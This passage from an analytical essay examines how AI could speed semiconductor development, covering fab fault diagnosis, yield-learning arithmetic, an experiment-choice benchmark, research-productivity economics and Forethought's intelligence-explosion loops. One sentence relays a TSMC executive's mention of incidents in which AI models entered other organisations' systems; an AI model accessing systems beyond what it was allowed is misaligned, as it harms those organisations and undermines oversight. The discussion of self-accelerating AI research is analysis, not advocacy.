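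Neither company has published a number for any of these uses. NVIDIA calls the reduction in process variation "significant" and the scheduling gains "notable", but the only figures in its announcement are for mask computation and chemistry simulation. Chipmakers guard their yields closely, so the missing numbers don't mean the gains are small.

*TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC's A14 is developing faster than N2 did at the same stage. AI may have contributed, but the main reason is probably that A14 uses the same general type of transistor as N2, so TSMC had already learned how to make the stacked sheets.

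### Predicting measurements

Fabs measure only some of their wafers after each step, because measurement takes time and needs expensive machines. Virtual metrology predicts the measurements for the other wafers from data that the processing machine recorded.

Suppose a machine deposits a film. It records the temperature, pressure, gas flows and duration of every run. Engineers measure the film on some of the wafers and train a model to predict its thickness from these records. The model can then estimate the thickness on every wafer, and control software uses the estimate to correct the next run:

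new time = old time + *g* × (target thickness − predicted thickness) / growth rate

The factor *g* lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the software from overreacting to noise. If the target thickness is 20 nanometres, the predicted thickness is 20.6, the film grows by 0.5 nanometres a second and *g* is 0.5, the software shortens the next run by 0.6 seconds. Without the prediction, the machine might process many more wafers before a measurement revealed the drift.

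The records don't include everything that affects the thickness. The pattern already on the wafer affects how the film grows, so a model trained on one product may be wrong about another. Engineers can reduce this error by giving the model information about the chip's layout. The machine also changes as it ages. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fabs Begin Ramping Up Machine Learning* explains that engineers have to keep monitoring a model after they approve it, because drift and process changes can alter the relationship it learned. This monitoring requires them to keep measuring real wafers.

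### Finding the faulty step

Conventional monitoring gives each signal from a machine its own upper and lower limits. Semiconportal argues that advanced chips need methods that look at many signals together. For example, two temperatures might normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95. If the first is two standard deviations above its average while the second is two below, neither crosses the usual limit of three. But the difference between them is nearly 13 times its own standard deviation, so a program that compares the two would raise an alarm.

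Finding out which step caused a defect is harder. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (Hu, Marandi and Modarres, 2026) reports that one lot goes through 1,000 to 2,000 steps on 16-nanometre and newer nodes. If the fab keeps all the images, measurements and machine logs, each lot produces 300 to 800 gigabytes of data.

Engineers often begin by checking which machines the bad lots have in common. Suppose a process has 1,500 steps, each with five interchangeable machines, and five lots have gone wrong. At any one step, the probability that all five lots used the same machine by chance is (1/5)⁴, or 0.16%. Over 1,500 steps, this should happen two or three times, and each time engineers would suspect a machine that had nothing to do with the problem. With eight bad lots, such coincidences would be rare, but the fab would have lost three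 more lots.

Recording more signals does not remove this difficulty, because it also produces more chance correlations. Engineers need to know which connections make physical sense. Hu and colleagues tested a system that stores this knowledge as rules. It learns what is normal from 20 good lots made with the same product, machine and recipe. When yield falls, software looks for signals that changed together and proposes rules linking them to the loss. Engineers then accept or reject these rules. The accepted rules allow for degrees, so a slightly low signal counts as weak evidence even before it crosses a fixed limit.

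The system uses a language model only when the rules leave several possible explanations. The model reads maintenance logs and reports of earlier incidents, and the system treats its answer as one more piece of evidence.

In one case, an electrical measurement related to capacitance was drifting down while another, related to oxide film thickness, was drifting up, though both were still within their limits. The language model concluded from the old reports that similar drifts had often come from a failing temperature control in a gas supply after recent maintenance. Engineers checked the gas supply within six hours. Hu and colleagues estimate from past incidents that this prevented a yield loss of about 10%, though nobody can know how the wafers would have turned out otherwise.

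They compared three methods on 117 lots from six months of production at a working fab:

| Method | Hours until detection | Further hours to find the cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional monitoring | 7.4 | 7.8 | 15.2 |
| Language model with document search | 3.1 | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| Rules combined with language model | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Engineers also spent less time sorting through each alert, 18 minutes instead of 72. The fab monitored more than 3,200 signals, so with limits at three standard deviations, about nine normal signals would cross them by chance at every check. This helps explain why conventional alarms take up so much time.

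Detecting the fault earlier accounted for 6.2 of the 10.5 hours saved. If the faulty machine processes 50 wafers an hour, stopping it that much sooner spares about 300 wafers, which would sell for about $9 million at N2 prices.

Hu's company, DML Inc., shares its name with the rule system, so an independent test would be useful. The fab made chips on a process of about 40 nanometres, far from the leading edge. Engineers had already found and confirmed the cause in every case used for the comparison, so the results do not show how the system would handle a fault the engineers had failed to explain.

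### When the process or the defect is new

Diagnosis from past data works best when a good process goes wrong, but on a new node the process has often never worked well. The system needs 20 good lots to learn what is normal, and early in development there may be none. Engineers also keep changing the recipes on purpose, which makes older data less reliable as a guide.

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. A program trained on scratches, particles and broken lines may assign a new kind of defect to the most similar of these classes, or dismiss it as harmless. Software can flag unfamiliar images for an engineer, and NVIDIA reports that TSMC's tools need less relabelling and retraining when defect types change. But after recognising a new defect, engineers may still have to cut through the chip to see what happened, then run more wafers to test their explanation.

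A language model that knows some physics and chemistry might suggest a cause that nobody in the fab had seen before. We can learn little about this from the test at the 40-nanometre fab, because the instructions prohibited the model from proposing new causal relationships. That restriction makes sense in production, where a plausible but wrong explanation can waste wafers. In research, engineers might accept more wrong suggestions in return for an occasional good one.

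TSMC's co-chief operating officer, Y.J. Mii, told students in Taipei in September 2026 that the company did not yet find AI very useful for creating the next generation of chip technology (凤凰网, *台积电COO：AI像三岁超人，在尖端芯片设计上不太实用*, 2026, relaying a Bloomberg report). He said AI could not help with limits facing A14 and A10, such as a lack of sufficiently capable equipment.

Three months earlier, C.C. Wei had said in NVIDIA's announcement that AI was strengthening TSMC's "technology leadership and manufacturing excellence". His statement is easier to reconcile with Mii's if AI helps TSMC more with running its fabs than with developing new nodes. Wei was commenting on products from one of TSMC's largest customers, so Mii's remarks are probably the better guide to research. But Mii spoke briefly and gave no examples of what TSMC had tried.

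### Data that companies do not share

Secrecy makes examples of rare faults even scarcer. A chipmaker knows its recipes and which of its chips failed. The company that built the chipmaker's machines knows how they work and has other customers with similar ones, but it usually cannot see its customers' full recipes or yields. If these companies pooled their information, a model might recognise a fault the first time it occurred in one fab because it had already occurred in another.

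Chipmakers have good reasons not to share yield data or recipes. Competitors could tell from yield data how far along a new node is, and a recipe may be the result of years of work. Mii said TSMC was particularly cautious about using AI with sensitive research data, because employees who used it carelessly could leak or lose information. Mii also mentioned incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other organisations' systems, and compared AI to a three-year-old Superman that is powerful but doesn't know what damage it can do.

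TSMC could avoid some of this risk by running models on its own isolated computers. Those models would still learn mainly from TSMC's wafers, but it makes so many that this may not limit it much. Secrecy is a bigger problem for equipment makers, newcomers such as Rapidus and outside researchers. Hu and colleagues used a mature process partly for confidentiality, and even that dataset is not public.

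### Which part of the climb AI shortens

The time needed to reach a good yield is roughly:

total time = number of cycles × (time in the fab + time for analysis and decisions)

Suppose a new process starts with 0.5 defects per square centimetre and each cycle removes a third of those that remain. After four cycles the density is just under 0.1. The table assumes that a wafer spends 120 days in the fab and that engineers need another 14 days to analyse the results and decide what to change:

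| Improvement | Cycles | Days per cycle | Total days | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 134 | 536 | – |
| Analysis takes 7 days instead of 14 | 4 | 127 | 508 | 5% |
| Each cycle removes 42% of defects instead of a third | 3 | 134 | 402 | 25% |
| Wafers spend 50 days in the fab instead of 120 | 4 | 64 | 256 | 52% |

These totals are longer than in a real fab, where lots overlap and engineers use short loops. Analysis would also take up a larger share of those shorter cycles. But for problems that appear only in finished chips, faster analysis alone saves little time. The ten and a half hours saved at the 40-nanometre fab are less than half a percent of 120 days.

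AI could save more by reducing the number of cycles. It might find several causes in the same set of wafers, or rule out a wrong explanation before engineers spend months testing it. This is plausible because better diagnosis should help engineers choose what to change. But TSMC has not published how many cycles its models save, and the measured results come from faults in established processes.

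Shortening each cycle would save the most time in this example, but AI can only partly do this. Better scheduling can cut the waiting time. Virtual metrology and earlier fault detection let engineers act before the final test, at least on problems that leave a trace in the machine data. These methods don't make a film grow faster or reveal how a circuit will behave after the remaining steps.

Rapidus hopes to shorten the cycle mainly with different equipment. Many fabs process wafers in batches at some steps, so the first wafers wait for the batch to fill, and every wafer in it gets the same treatment. Rapidus processes every wafer individually, so its engineers can change the settings from one wafer to the next and get many results from a single lot.

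Ishimaru, presenting the company's case, argues that engineers must collect and analyse more data from each wafer as well as keep the cycle short. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports that Rapidus feeds these data into AI models to speed up yield learning. AI could be more useful there than in a conventional fab, since it would have more varied examples and engineers could test its suggestions sooner.

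But single-wafer equipment is more complex and expensive than batch equipment, and some of it processes fewer wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warns that this could lengthen production cycles, which Rapidus promises to shorten. The company's reported trouble with memory cells also suggests that quick feedback has not yet made up for its lack of experience.

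## Why some steps speed up more than others, and how the steps add up

A circuit designer can test an idea on a computer overnight, while an engineer raising the yield of a new node may wait four months for a finished wafer. This difference explains much of where AI has helped so far. It also limits how much sooner a new node can arrive when only some steps get faster.

### Comparing the six cases

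In each case, the table describes one trial, an attempt that shows engineers whether an idea works. Some entries are rough, especially the durations for masks and etching.

| Case | Cost of a trial | Duration | Accuracy of the simulator | Who holds the data | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Computing time | Minutes to hours | Nearly exact for logic, within about 5% for performance | The chip's designer | None before tape-out |
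| Mask computation | Computing time, plus test wafers when the process changes | Hours, longer with test wafers | Good for light, weaker for resist | The chipmaker | Printing and measuring test patterns |
| Lithography machines | A new component, or a machine costing up to $400 million | Months to years | Useful for single components | ASML and its suppliers | Building and running hardware |
| Etching and deposition | $1,250 to $2,000 per recipe in Lam's game | Hours to days | Often right about trends, wrong about sizes | Chipmakers and equipment makers, separately | Processing and measuring a wafer |
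| New materials | A calculation, then test wires | Hours to calculate, weeks or months to age the wires | Good for perfect crystals, poor for very thin wires | Partly public, partly with research centres and chipmakers | Growing, etching and ageing films |
| Yield on a new node | Finished wafers worth about $30,000 each | 12 days for a short loop, about 120 for a full cycle | None for the whole process | The chipmaker | A thousand steps or more |

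The simulator's accuracy explains most of the pattern, because it largely determines three of the other columns. If engineers trust a simulation, they can run the trial on a computer, where it costs little, ends quickly and needs no physical work. This is why OpenAI's agents could test hundreds of circuit changes overnight.

Six cases are too few to separate the factors statistically, but differences within a single case support the same conclusion. Researchers can now calculate a material's properties much faster, but they still have to age real wires for weeks. The material and the companies are the same in both stages, but a computer can give a trustworthy answer only in the first.

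Engineers often choose simplified resist models also because a simulator has to be fast enough to use, according to *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*. For etching, manufacturers widely use models that are fitted to experiments and leave out the physics. *EPreNet* cites a neural network that predicted etch bias, the change in a feature's size during etching, with an average error below 15%. If etching changes a line's width by 4 nanometres, a 15% error is 0.6 nanometres. Such a model still needs data from etched wafers.

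No simulator covers the whole process, partly because the steps affect one another. Some hidden defects also appear only after a transistor has switched billions of times (*Reliability Analysis of Semiconductor Material Processing for Advanced Integrated Circuit Chip Manufacturing*).

Access to data explains less of why some steps speed up more than others. TSMC has the data from both its running fabs and its new nodes, but its co-chief operating officer says AI is not yet very useful for developing the next generation. A new node produces less data than a mature one, so how much data there is probably matters more than who owns it.

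Yield in a running fab fits the explanation worst. No simulator covers the full process and a wafer takes months to finish, yet software at the 40-nanometre fab cut the time needed to find a fault by more than two thirds. The fab was already producing the data, and engineers could check a diagnosis by inspecting the suspect machine, without waiting for new wafers. AI therefore seems to help most where engineers can check its answers quickly and cheaply. They most often do this with an accurate simulator, but other checks, such as inspecting a machine, can also work.

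### The arithmetic of a chain

Amdahl's formula, which limits the speed of mask software, also applies to a chain of development steps. If AI can shorten a share *p* of the total time, and makes that part *s* times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a node takes 36 months to develop, half of them spent on thinking and computing. A tenfold speed-up cuts those 18 months to 1.8, so the node takes about 20 months. Even if thinking and computing took no time, the node would still take 18 months.

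| Share AI can shorten | Months with a tenfold speed-up | Minimum months | Density growth per year at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26.3 | 25.2 | 9% |
| 50% | 19.8 | 18.0 | 13% |
| 70% | 13.3 | 10.8 | 22% |

The shares are illustrative, since chipmakers do not publish how they divide their time. The last column assumes that the interval between nodes also starts at 36 months and shrinks in proportion, and that each node still multiplies density by 1.2. On those assumptions, AI would have to cut the time by more than 80% to restore the old density growth of 41% a year.

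If AI can take on half of the work, increasing its speed-up from tenfold to infinite saves less than two more months. Beyond a certain point, more capable AI therefore helps only if it can take on a larger share of the work.

The share should include only time that delays the node. NVIDIA says that Alsemy, a company that uses AI to model transistors, has cut modelling time from months to minutes. This makes a node arrive sooner only if other work had to wait for the modelling.

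Jalapeño's dates give a rough example from a real project. If the coding stage would normally have taken 18 of the project's 42 months, *p* is 43%. Even if OpenAI had finished that stage instantly, the rest would still have taken 24 months.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, extends the formula to several stages that speed up by different amounts:

new time / old time = *h* + *w*₁/*s*₁ + *w*₂/*s*₂ + …

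Each *w* is a stage's share of the original time, each *s* is its speed-up, and *h* is the extra time needed to check and manage the AI's work. Wang's middle scenario for a custom chip looks like this:

| Stage | Original share | Speed-up | New share of the original time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and coding | 15% | 4 | 3.8% |
| Verification | 35% | 2 | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 | 16.0% |
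| Fabrication and assembly | 20% | 1.03 | 19.4% |
| Testing the finished chip | 10% | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| Extra checking and management | – | – | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | 1.47 | 68% |

Wang invented both the shares and the speed-ups to show how the formula works, so the 1.47 is not a forecast. But the example shows why it is a mistake to multiply the large gains that software companies advertise. Coding speeds up the most, but verification saves more time because it was the longer stage. Fabrication's share of the project time rises from a fifth to more than a quarter.

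### Better judgement instead of more experiments

Amdahl's formula treats the list of steps as fixed, which is too pessimistic if AI can make some of them unnecessary. A design error that escapes verification can force a company to make new masks and send the chip through the fab again. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects reportedly succeeded with their first silicon. Suppose a second attempt adds six months. If better verification cut the share of projects that need one from 86% to 50%, the average project would finish about two months sooner without the fab working any faster. Better verification could save time overall even if it took a little longer.

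Process engineers could save time in the same way by choosing experiments better. The best measurement of this skill comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

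Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. They then compared how much computing time the two sides needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = time the best expert needed / time the model needed

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The figure for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

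A similar gain on wafers would break the 18-month limit. Suppose the 36 months consist of 18 months of thinking and computing, 10.8 months of experiments, and 7.2 months of work that no insight can remove, such as installing machines. If thinking becomes ten times faster and engineers need 2.3 times fewer rounds of experiments, the total is:

18/10 + 10.8/2.3 + 7.2 = 13.7 months

There are good reasons to expect less in chip engineering. Scoring a result in *TasteVal* usually took under ten minutes, so a model could learn from its mistakes many times within one attempt. The models also had a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of the earlier Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Engineers with a failing chip often have to work out what went wrong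 from indirect measurements, which is more like working with the scoring method hidden.

The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Failing to repeat experiments would be a problem in a fab, where wafers and machines vary and a false lead can waste months.

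However, expensive experiments make careful thought more worthwhile. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, though the result is also consistent with no gain in efficiency. At their price of $2.50 an hour, the computing for all the experiments in one attempt cost at most $100. One etch recipe in Lam's game cost at least ten times as much, so a chipmaker could pay for a lot of extra thinking to avoid one bad wafer.

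Recipe development may also suit these models because it often consists of adjusting and combining known methods. In *TasteVal*, both the models and the experts did this in nearly all their submissions, and no submission had a truly new component.

### How far can thought replace experiments?

Economists have a more general formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. With the same *p*, and *s* times as much thinking as today:

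overall speed-up = ((1 − *p*) + *p* × *s*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily thought can replace experiments, which becomes easier as ρ rises towards zero. At ρ = −1, the formula is exactly Amdahl's. If *p* is one half, unlimited thinking gives a speed-up of at most 2 when ρ is −1, 4 when it is −0.5, and 32 when it is −0.2.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses this formula for AI research and gives a limit of about 30 for ρ = −0.2. It also quotes researchers at Epoch AI, who know of no good estimate of how strongly insight and experiments depend on each other in that field, and there is even less evidence for chips.

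The highest of these limits, a speed-up of 32, cannot apply to a node. It would cut 36 months to about five weeks, but a 2-nanometre wafer typically spends 17 weeks in the fab. Engineers need at least one full run, and probably several, to show that the process works. AI may still replace many of the earlier experiments, so the true limit could be well above 2.

### Running experiments and nodes in parallel

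Companies can also spend money to save time by running several experiments at once. Suppose the right setting for a step lies in one of 16 equal ranges, and a finished wafer shows only whether its setting was too high or too low. If engineers test one wafer at a time, each result halves the possibilities, so they need four wafers and four rounds. With three wafers per round, they need six wafers and two rounds. With 15 wafers, they need only one round. If each round takes 120 days, using 15 wafers instead of four saves almost a year.

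All 15 wafers would fit in one lot of 25 on single-wafer machines like Rapidus's. But when settings interact, the number of wafers needed rises quickly. Testing every combination of two such settings takes 225 wafers, and testing every combination of eleven is impractical. AI could help by choosing a small set of combinations likely to be informative.

Some experiments have to follow others, however much a company spends. One defect can hide another until engineers fix the first, and they can't design the next test until they see the result of the last one. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, makes the same point about a robot factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The factory's engineers need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements, so no number of extra engineers would double its productivity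 in ten minutes. Trammell notes that an accurate simulator of the production line would allow more tests in parallel, which is another reason simulators matter.

Chipmakers already develop successive nodes in parallel. If they start nodes at regular intervals:

interval between nodes = development time / number of nodes in progress

If a node takes six years to develop and a company has two teams working on successive nodes, a new node arrives every three years. A third team would reduce the interval to two years without speeding up any step. But the company would have to pay for more test wafers and equipment, and earn back the cost of each fab before the next node replaced it. The teams would also learn less from one another, because each would start before the previous team had found the problems with its node. TSMC progressed faster on A14 than on N2, which suggests that this learning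 is valuable.

### Robots in fabs and laboratories

Robots could shorten some of the physical work. Modern fabs already move wafers between machines automatically, so chipmakers are now looking at using robots for maintenance and inspection.

Lam Research sells Dextro, a robotic arm on a mobile base that takes apart and reassembles parts of chipmaking machines. A Samsung manager told The Robot Report that its error-free work improves yield and called it a milestone toward an autonomous fab. For now, a technician or engineer operates it, according to Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset*. Samsung has since set up its own fab robot team, which will probably start with preventive maintenance (Wang, 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are also working on a common standard for charging robots (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and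 Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*).

The clearest results come from GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker. Two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots have patrolled the equipment rooms beneath its Singapore fab since April 2026. *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스* (최, 2026) reports that they had made more than 90,000 inspections by November, with a mission success rate of 99%. At the company's Vermont plant, Spot reads gauges and looks for overheating pumps and motors, which is useful but much simpler than repairing an etch chamber. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026) reports that the company plans to start testing the humanoid robot Atlas in early 2027. It is therefore too early to know how much skilled work a humanoid can take over.

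Better maintenance could shorten queues more than it speeds up the machines. In the simple queue described earlier, a lot waits 19 times its processing time when a machine is busy 95% of the time. If the machine could handle 5% more wafers, the same workload would keep it busy only 90.5% of the time, and the wait would fall by about half. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites an industry analysis that found throughput gains of 3 to 5% from selected uses of AI in fabs. But a fab that can sell every wafer will probably use the extra capacity to start more of them, which would lengthen the queue again.

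Laboratories are harder to automate because much of their equipment was built for people to operate. Yanguas-Gil describes a deposition reactor at Argonne where researchers added software that turns an AI agent's requests into a small set of permitted commands. Mistakes can damage expensive equipment, and in chipmaking, contamination can spread through several later steps before anyone notices.

If robots could load samples and measure them reliably, a laboratory that works 40 hours a week could run experiments for all 168 hours, about four times as long. Fabs already run day and night, so they have much less idle time to use.

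## Would more research effort quicken Moore's law?

If AI did much of the thinking behind new chips, the industry would in effect gain many researchers. Research effort has already grown on a smaller scale. Chip companies did far more research in the 2010s than in the 1970s, and economists have compared the extra effort with the resulting progress.

### Eighteen times the effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

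growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Growth here means the increase in the number of transistors on a processor, which doubled about every two years. That is 35% a year if compounded continuously, or the familiar 41% if measured from one year to the next.

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then dividing it by the average income of men with a university degree to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, they report that effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate described by Moore's law stayed roughly constant. The same amount of research therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about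 every ten years.

The size of the fall in research productivity is uncertain because it depends on which research is counted, but Bloom and colleagues found a large fall however they counted. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. When the researchers counted each firm's research in proportion to its semiconductor patents, productivity fell eightfold. One of their broader counts gave a 26-fold fall.

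### Five doublings for one

An 18-fold increase in research effort is 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a processor doubled about 21.5 times, so each doubling of effort accompanied about five doublings of the transistor count. The growth rates, 35% for transistors and 7% for effort, give the same ratio. The counts that show effort rising eightfold and 26-fold give ratios of about 7 and 4.6.

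This sounds much more hopeful than an 18-fold fall in productivity, but the two readings are compatible. The industry needed ever more researchers to keep growth steady, and it got a great deal in return for them. Bloom and colleagues express both facts in one equation:

growth rate = α × *A*^(−β) × *S*

The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as transistor density rises. If growth is steady, β equals the growth of research effort divided by the growth of density, which is 7/35, or 0.2. Each time density doubles, the same research effort then produces 13% less growth. For the American economy as a whole, β is 3.4, so a doubling of productivity would cut the return on research by about 90%. Of the other estimates, only the one for cotton yields is lower than the one for chips. Research productivity in chips fell so fast despite the low β because companies kept adding researchers,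 who used up the easier ideas sooner.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether steady exponential growth is the right standard. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so doubling their density again added far more density than the first doubling did, and it is hardly surprising that this took more people.

The equation also gives a rough idea of what a sudden influx of AI researchers would do. With β at 0.2, density rises with the fifth power of all the research done so far. Suppose that total is growing by 7% a year when AI doubles the annual effort, which then stays at its new level. Density growth jumps from 35% to 70% a year. But the same annual effort adds a shrinking percentage to the total, so density growth is back at 35% after about seven years and keeps falling. A lasting acceleration requires effort to keep rising faster than it did before.

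### The returns since 2014

The hopeful ratio comes from decades when Moore's law held. Density now grows by about 6% a year. Bloom and colleagues' data end in 2014, so the growth of effort since then has to be an assumption. The table tries three rates, and adds the gain in energy efficiency that TSMC expects from A14, which is 10 to 13% a year:

| Assumed growth of research effort per year | Doublings of density per doubling of effort | Doublings of energy efficiency per doubling of effort |
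|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5 | 2.4–3.0 |
| 7%, as before 2014 | 0.9 | 1.4–1.7 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.0–1.2 |

If research effort has kept growing at its old pace, each doubling of effort now brings slightly less than one doubling of transistor density, compared with five before. Research productivity would then be about 13 times lower than in 2014 and more than 200 times lower than in 1971.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the fall. Bloom and colleagues counted transistors per processor, which also rises when companies make larger processors. They also assumed steady growth of 35% a year to the end of their period, although density growth had begun to slow before then. Still, if β had stayed at 0.2 and research effort had kept growing as before, density would have kept rising by 35% a year. It didn't, so the returns to research on density have almost certainly fallen below their long-run average.

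### Forethought's argument

The most developed case for acceleration comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress:

- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data used to build AI.
- In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips. This covers all the cognitive research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.
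- In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips. They would eventually do everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the fabs.

The chip technology loop is partly old. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. The historical returns to research therefore already include some help from computers. AI that does the research itself would be new, and it would make the number of researchers grow with the supply of computing power.

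Whether such a loop accelerates depends on a number called *r*, the number of times output doubles when all the research done so far doubles. If better chips bring a proportional increase in AI research, then:

time for next doubling of research = time for last doubling × 2^(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long, and progress is exponential. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.9, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before.

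*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a companion note by the same three writers, estimates *r* for chips. They start with an *r* of about 5 for computing power per dollar, based on historical data on all the inputs to hardware research. They reduce it to 3 because they assume that human thought makes up 60% of those inputs, then double it to 6 because more computing power can run more AI researchers and also train more capable ones. They lower it to about 4 because the easier improvements are gone, then lower it again, without saying by how much, because experts believe present chip technology is nearing its limits. They think the result is still comfortably above 1.

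On this basis, they estimate about a 65% chance that the chip technology loop alone would sustain accelerating progress. For chips and software together, they estimate 75%, because the *r* values of the two loops are added together. They call the note rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation.

The result depends heavily on using computing power per dollar as the measure of output. If density is the output instead and effort still grows by 7% a year, the same method starts at 0.9 rather than 5. Multiplying by 0.6 and then by 2 gives 1.1, before any reduction for physical limits. That is too close to 1 to say whether a loop driven by density alone would speed up or fade. With TSMC's figures for energy efficiency, the result is between 1.7 and 2.1.

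Computing power per dollar is the right measure for Forethought's purpose, because AI researchers need computation, however densely the transistors are packed. But some of the past growth in computing power per dollar came from gains that designers can't repeat. In Bill Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's thousandfold improvement, narrower number formats accounted for four of the ten doublings, and formats are already down to 4 bits. An *r* based on that period is probably too high for future progress.

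### Wafers and laboratories as research

The research budgets behind these estimates paid for test wafers, machines and laboratories as well as thinking. Bloom and colleagues say that research spending typically includes equipment and materials, and that their number of "researchers" is spending converted into units of people. AI could greatly increase the amount of thinking without a matching increase in equipment and materials.

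Davidson and colleagues are aware of this. They define chip technology as "virtual" work but expect AI to automate it later than software, partly because hardware experiments must happen in the physical world. They reduce 5 to 3 to allow for the other inputs.

The allowance is only large enough if thought can replace experiments fairly easily. Multiplying *r* by 0.6 amounts to assuming that a thousand times as much thought, with no more experiments, is worth 1,000^0.6 or 63 times as much research. In the formula from the previous section, this is the case in which ρ, which describes how easily thought can replace experiments, is zero. Lower values give much smaller gains when thought makes up 60% of the inputs:

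| Value of ρ | Ten times the thought | A thousand times the thought | Unlimited thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as Forethought's calculation implies | 4.0 | 63 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 3.5 | 20 | 98 |
| −0.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| −1, as in Amdahl's formula | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The assumptions make little difference for a tenfold increase in thought but a large difference for a thousandfold increase, and an intelligence explosion involves increases at least that large. If ρ is well below zero, *r* starts high and then drops towards zero as thinking outpaces experiments. The loop would speed up progress at first, but the supply of wafers would then limit it.

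We can't determine ρ from historical data because companies raised their spending on people and equipment together. Nobody has seen what happens when the amount of thinking grows a thousandfold while the number of test wafers stays the same. The 60% figure is also an assumption.

This objection has two good replies. First, better researchers get more out of each wafer, as the best models did with computing time in *TasteVal*. Second, the number of experiments can grow, because if AI makes the economy richer, companies can pay for more test wafers and laboratories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a model where research in one field also makes research in others more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors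 leads to a "singularity", or runaway growth, within six years.

They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this result if AI takes over more tasks fast enough. That condition is hard to meet in chipmaking. AI can quickly take over planning an experiment, but the wafer still spends months in a fab, and extra money does little to shorten a series of experiments that depend on one another.

### Do the slowest parts set the pace?

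Each loop has a delay. Davidson and colleagues estimate the software delay at about three months, the time needed to train a leading model. For chip technology, engineers need months to bring an improvement into the factory, then many more months to make enough of the new chips. A fab can start on a new design within weeks, but making as many new chips as there are AI chips today would take about a year, judging by how fast Nvidia's revenue has grown. For chip production, the delay is the years it takes to build a fab.

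These delays differ even within the chip technology loop. Existing fabs can often make a new design straight away, while an improvement to an EUV machine has to wait until ASML builds the improved machine and a chipmaker installs it. New materials can take longer still. Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why these slow parts need not hold back the rest.

They expect AI to speed up the quick parts first, and the resulting progress to shorten the long delays. For example, AI already made far more capable by better software might find a faster way to build a fab. They also believe the slow parts often contribute little. They think chip design and ASML's research drive more of the progress in chips than basic materials science does.

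Evidence from Nvidia supports them on computing power. Smaller transistors directly accounted for only 1.3 of the ten doublings in Dally's breakdown, so designers could have made most of the progress with a much slower sequence of nodes. The argument is much weaker for density. Designers can pack cells more tightly, but large further gains depend on stacked transistors, new wiring metals and finer lithography, which are slow to develop.

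Forethought's estimate of months for bringing new technology into a fab is also too short for a new node. TSMC's chief executive says a node takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production. If AI became able in 2027 to do all the thinking for a node that TSMC was just starting, that node would reach high volume between 2032 and 2034 at today's pace. Even if AI halved the total time, the node would arrive in late 2029 at the earliest. Nodes already in development could benefit sooner, but engineers have already settled many of their main features.

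A loop with a delay can still accelerate as long as each round brings a large enough gain, but the early rounds take years. Davidson and colleagues accept this in their most gradual scenario, in which progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later.

### How much room physics leaves

However strong the loop, it ends when chips can't get any better. The firmest limit applies to energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

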